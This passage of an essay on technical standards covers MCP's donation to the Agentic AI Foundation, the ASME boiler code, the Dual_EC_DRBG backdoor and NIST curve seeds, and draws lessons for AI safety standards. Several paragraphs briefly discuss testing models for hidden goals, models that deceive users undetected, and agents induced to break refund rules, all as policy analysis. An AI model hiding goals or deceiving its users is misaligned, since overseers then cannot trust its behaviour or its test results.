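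After a year, MCP had 10,000 active servers and its software kits were downloaded more than 97 million times a month, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same software repeatedly. It is more impressive that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted a protocol from a competitor, Anthropic. In the game between Alder and Birch, the designer's bonus would probably be small here, because MCP was open and free to use. OpenAI therefore gave up little by accepting it and gained access to thousands of tools.

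On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists the top-tier members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In early 2026 the foundation announced 97 more members and a chairman for its governing board, David Nalley. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* says that MCP would be run as before, with its maintainers making the decisions and taking account of what users want.

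MCP's first official extension, which lets tools show interactive screens inside a chat, came out on 26 January 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation says neutral ownership of MCP made it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to work on the extension together. Neutral ownership may well have helped, but ChatGPT supported MCP before Anthropic donated it. The donation probably matters more for the future, because it makes it harder for Anthropic to turn the protocol to its own advantage once everyone depends on it.

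### Which lessons apply to safety requirements

A safety test that laboratories have already used would have much the same advantage that working software gave TCP/IP over OSI. Before a committee standardises a test for hidden goals, several laboratories should run it on the same models and compare their results. A test that exists only on paper could easily end up like OSI, with official support but few users.

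WAPI's secrecy is a less straightforward warning for AI safety standards. Experts can publish a good encryption algorithm without weakening it, since the security comes from the key, but a safety test needs questions that developers have not seen. A committee could publish the method and scoring rules and let independent laboratories keep the questions secret, though others would then have to trust those laboratories.

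Network effects slightly encourage developers to adopt a shared test method. If twenty developers use the same test, customers can compare their models, so a twenty-first developer has a reason to use it too. A developer that expects a poor score has a reason to avoid it. Network effects do not encourage developers to adopt a pass mark, because a model that meets it does not become more useful when other models also meet it.

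Safety rules therefore depend mainly on outside pressure, and access to a large market is one of the strongest forms of it. China's failure with WAPI suggests that a government can credibly threaten to exclude products only if it can manage without them. China is better placed to enforce its rules on chatbots, because companies such as Baidu and DeepSeek already offer Chinese alternatives. A country that relies on foreign frontier models would lose much more by carrying out this threat.

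A bad vote can also do more lasting damage when the standard is about safety rather than compatibility. Engineers could ignore OSI and use something that worked. But if companies packed a national committee to get a weak safety standard, they would have no reason to abandon it, and a law might treat following it as proof of compliance.

A safety rule can sometimes be built into a compatibility standard, so that products that ignore the rule don't work with others. 802.11i did this for Wi-Fi security, since a network that required its encryption would not admit a laptop without it. MCP's maintainers could similarly require a supervisor's digital signature on every refund above €100. If payment companies rejected unsigned requests, an agent could not pay those refunds without the signature. Payment companies would have good reason to insist on signatures, because fraud costs them money. But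 a payment program can check only what is in the request, so it could not verify that the supervisor had read the claim before signing or that the agent had described it honestly.

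## What past safety and security standards show

A boiler maker in 1900 could save money by using thinner steel, and the boiler would still connect to everyone's pipes and engines. Network effects like those behind TCP/IP did not push makers towards safe designs. Even so, American engineers wrote a safety standard for boilers, and nearly every state has since made it law.

### Boilers before the code

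On 27 April 1865, three of the four boilers on the Mississippi steamship Sultana exploded, and more than 1,500 people died. Nobody ever established the cause, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

Boilers also exploded in factories and sawmills. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 American explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. ASME gives 159 for the same year and more than 2,000 for the 1880s. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so at least one in 500 exploded each year on average. At that rate, a boiler run for 20 years had about a 4 per cent chance of exploding. Owners were also raising the typical pressure, from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

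In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A five-member board then drafted a short set of rules, which the state legislature endorsed. One rule limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi. In 1911 ASME set up a committee to write specifications for wider use, and the first edition of its Boiler Code, dated 1914, filled 114 small pages.

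### Turning safety into measurements

An inspector cannot measure safety directly, so the code relied on quantities that he could measure. Steam pressure stretches the wall of a cylindrical boiler, and the stress grows with the boiler's radius and falls with the thickness of the plate. The code set the highest permitted working pressure as

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

Here S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, R the inside radius, and E the strength of the riveted seam as a share of the solid plate's. F is a safety factor, which was 5 for new boilers. For a boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 psi, and a seam 80 per cent as strong as the plate, the limit is 22,000 divided by 150, or about 147 psi. The finished boiler also had to hold water at one and a half times its limit, or 220 psi. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that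 failed this test would normally leak or tear instead of exploding.

This requirement is verifiable because two inspectors with a ruler, a pressure gauge and the steelmaker's stamp should reach the same verdict. The factor of 5 covers what the formula leaves out, such as corrosion and hidden flaws. Engineers did not derive that factor from a complete theory. *Learning from Ignorance* (Safety in Engineering, 2022) describes decades of largely empirical progress, in which designers and operators learned from accidents.

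### How states and insurers made the code binding

Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who made boilers, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. ASME's boiler code was not binding until a state adopted it. California adopted it through its Industrial Accident Commission, which had the power to set safety standards and reprinted the code in its boiler orders.

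Boiler makers who sold in several states had reason to want uniform rules, since they might otherwise need a different boiler for each state. From 1919 the National Board, an association of the states' boiler authorities, worked towards what its early leader C.O. Myers called "one code, one inspector, and one stamp" (National Board). A boiler with the stamp was easier to sell across state lines, so the safety standard gained some of the appeal of a compatibility standard. ASME reports that 49 states and all Canadian provinces have adopted parts of the code.

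Insurers did much of the boiler inspection. A British company began combining inspection with insurance in 1859, and Hartford followed in the United States in 1866, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. In 2005 the insurance industry still did about 80 per cent of the legally required inspections (Claims Journal, 2005). An insurer pays when a boiler it has passed explodes, so it has a much stronger reason to find faults than the auditors in Gujarat, whose clients chose and paid them.

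### How much credit the code deserves

Catastrophic explosions of pressure vessels are now extremely rare. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding", and *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards. But ASME's histories give no count of explosions after 1914 to compare with the 2,000 in the 1880s. Even if explosions fell steeply, the fall would have had several causes, because steel also improved and many factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. A fair test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early with those in states that adopted it late.

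Research on related rules supports a more modest claim, that the boiler code probably sped up an improvement that had already begun and spread it to owners who would otherwise have been slow to adopt it. American steamboats were already getting steadily safer per passenger-mile before Congress regulated their boilers. An 1838 law made no clear difference, but a stricter 1852 law greatly reduced explosions at first. *Running out of steam* (2007) examined whether federal locomotive inspectors deserved the credit they claimed for improvements between 1912 and 1940. Written sources suggest that the inspectors sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, though fewer defects need not mean proportionately fewer deaths.

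### What made boilers easier to standardise than AI

Nancy Leveson's essay comparing early steam engines with computer software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), describes how engineers in the first half of the nineteenth century learned a lot about how steam drives an engine while still knowing little about why boilers exploded. Later engineers could calculate stress and knew that thicker plate was stronger, so they could use a large safety factor to compensate for what they didn't know. AI developers are in a similar position to the early engineers, since they know how to train a capable model but cannot predict whether it will deceive its users. They also have no equivalent of plate thickness that they could increase fivefold for safety.

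Boiler explosions were impossible to hide, but their causes could be hard to establish. After one in Canton, Ohio, in 1910, the superintendent insisted that the boilers, installed the previous autumn, had been in perfect condition, while others blamed the valves (Farm Collector). Inspectors can improve rules by counting accidents, even without knowing their causes. If most deaths in a two-year inspection cycle occur in the year without an inspection, the National Board sees a clear reason to inspect every year. Shops could likewise use records of wrongful refunds to check whether they cluster after model updates. Counting works badly for deception, because nobody records an incident when a model deceives people successfully.

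Boilers also changed slowly. Their typical pressure took 40 years to rise from 30 to 80 psi, and a boiler built to one edition of the code could stay in use for many years. The code still had to grow, reaching more than 16,000 large pages in its 2001 edition. Between editions, ASME issues "Code Cases", which permit materials that existing rules do not cover. An AI committee could use a similar process to approve a new test method without reopening the whole standard. But it would have to work much faster, since developers may replace a model within months.

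Insurers can price boiler insurance because explosions are frequent enough to count and usually happen one at a time. If 10,000 shops use agents that run on the same AI model, and an update makes the model accept forged receipts, all of the shops may file claims in the same week. The insurer could manage this risk by capping how much each agent may pay out in a day. It could not cap the damage from a frontier model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and no premium would be enough to cover that damage.

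The refund agent meets these conditions fairly well because its payments can be counted, the shop can freeze the model for a year, and an insurer can limit the loss. A requirement about hidden goals in a frontier model meets almost none of these conditions.

### How a suspect random number generator became a standard

Anyone could test the boiler formula by bursting a boiler, but a flaw in a security standard may be known only to the person who put it there. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA), was suspected of having such a flaw. The NSA both makes and breaks codes for the US government.

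Encryption needs secret numbers that nobody can predict, and computers usually produce them by using a formula to stretch a small amount of true randomness into many numbers. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the NSA's formula, Dual_EC_DRBG, reached users through standards bodies. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries voting approved a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee's draft standard on random numbers, which did not include the formula. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied 153 pages of replacement text that did include it, as did the standard published in 2005. NIST standardized the formula in June 2006, although researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had already shown that its output was not properly random. It was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

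The formula uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Adding s copies of P together gives sP. This is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from sP to s. At each step, the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ and uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

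Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. An attacker who has d and sees one output can reconstruct sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This reveals the next secret number and therefore all the generator's later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possible values.

A designer could have generated Q by a public method that kept anyone from knowing d. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. Anyone with that private key could use the back door. Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed" another way of generating Q and barred him from discussing it publicly.

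NIST kept the NSA's points. Its standard included a method for users to generate their own, but only products that used the original, suspect points could get government certification. The certification was also not very thorough. One certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, failed its own self-test whenever a user set it to use Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The withdrawal

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers and left the generator in the standard. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in RSA's software.

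In September 2013 newspapers reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. The documents appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using the generator. In April 2014, nearly seven years after the public warning, it removed the generator from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). ISO also withdrew its approval.

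Nobody has published d, so outsiders cannot demonstrate the attack with the original points. Bernstein and colleagues describe how they and other researchers instead put their own points into four encryption libraries. In the easiest case, the researchers recovered the secret state from an ordinary encrypted connection in under three seconds.

Part of the problem was that NIST had too little expertise to challenge the NSA. Kelsey wrote in a draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked others, including NSA staff, to check the mathematics. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more experts so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. AI committees that rely on developers to explain their own models have a similar weakness. NIST's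 revised standard also separated requirements that laboratories can test from recommendations that they cannot verify (NIST, 2015), much as ISO and IEC's drafting rules do.

### What experts asked about Simon and Speck

In 2014 the United States proposed two more NSA designs, Simon and Speck, to the same ISO and IEC subcommittee. Both are encryption methods for devices with little computing power. Two of their designers became editors of the project, responsible for answering objections. This time other delegates were suspicious from the start. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman said in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017).

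Ciphers of this kind scramble a message by repeating a simple step, called a round. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many they can break. If a cipher has 40 rounds and the best attack breaks 30, its security margin is 25 per cent. Experts asked the NSA for a design rationale explaining which attacks its designers had tried and how they had chosen the number of rounds.

The NSA first said that writing such a rationale was not the designers' job, but in 2017 it supplied an explanation that put every security margin above 25 per cent. Critics combined its figures and calculated that no version of Speck had a margin above 18.2 per cent. They also complained that the explanation mostly cited published research by outsiders and revealed little of the NSA's own analysis. At a meeting in Berlin that October, experts asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about every attack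 that academics published later, and whether it knew of any others, but the editors refused to answer.

The NSA did have a case. It formally attested that it knew of no technique that would let anyone, including itself, exploit either cipher (NSA). Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but acknowledged that trust in US government participants was "non-existent". Three national ballots in 2017 and early 2018 ended 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8, and only the second reached the two-thirds threshold.

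At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group cancelled it because the available information had not given members enough confidence, and stressed that it was not judging whether the ciphers were secure. The decision was sensible because similar ciphers already existed, so users lost little.

The cancellation also applied only to that project. Another committee, responsible for automatic identification, published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags that November, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The committee confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024 (ISO/IEC).

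### The seeds that turned out to be innocent

Unexplained constants also caused suspicion about the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000, which help secure much of the web. The standard derives each curve by putting a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably. A designer therefore can't pick a particular curve directly, but someone who knew of a secret weakness could try seed after seed until one produced a weak curve.

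The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. In 2019, the security engineer Steve Weis requested NIST's records on the choice of seeds, and NIST answered that it had none (MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, made the seeds from a joke about giving him and a colleague a raise.

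Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the company's AI had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock. P-256, the most widely used curve, goes back to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the program.

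The finding sharply limits how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the designers could also choose among the first 16 suitable candidates for each second, they had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. That is enough to find a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, but the attack critics had imagined required 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. The program also produces valid seeds that the NSA never published, about as many as it did publish. Valsorda found no good explanation for this, but his allowance of 16 candidates per second more than covers it.

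Dual_EC_DRBG remains suspect. It used the same curves, but its designers chose the constant Q separately, and the clock times do not account for Q. For years, outsiders could not tell the suspect constants from the harmless ones because the NSA had explained neither. A short note in 2000 with the program and the clock times would have let anyone check the curves' seeds.

### What AI committees could ask for

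An AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so a developer cannot justify each one as a cryptographer can justify a constant. But a committee could ask about the process that produced them. Assessors would need to know what data and rewards shaped the model, which attacks the developer tried, and which worked. The question that the NSA's editors refused to answer would also make a useful clause: "The developer shall disclose to the assessor every method it knows of that makes the agent break the refund rule." An assessor could never prove that the list was complete, but embedded evaluators could catch deliberate omissions.

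Test questions need similar protection, because a laboratory could choose ones that suit a favoured developer. If the questions are public, a lottery could select which ones to use after the developer has frozen the model, and anyone could repeat the selection. If they have to stay secret, the laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the full set before the test and the questions afterwards. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had swapped the questions and judge whether they were fair. The laboratory would need new questions for the next test.
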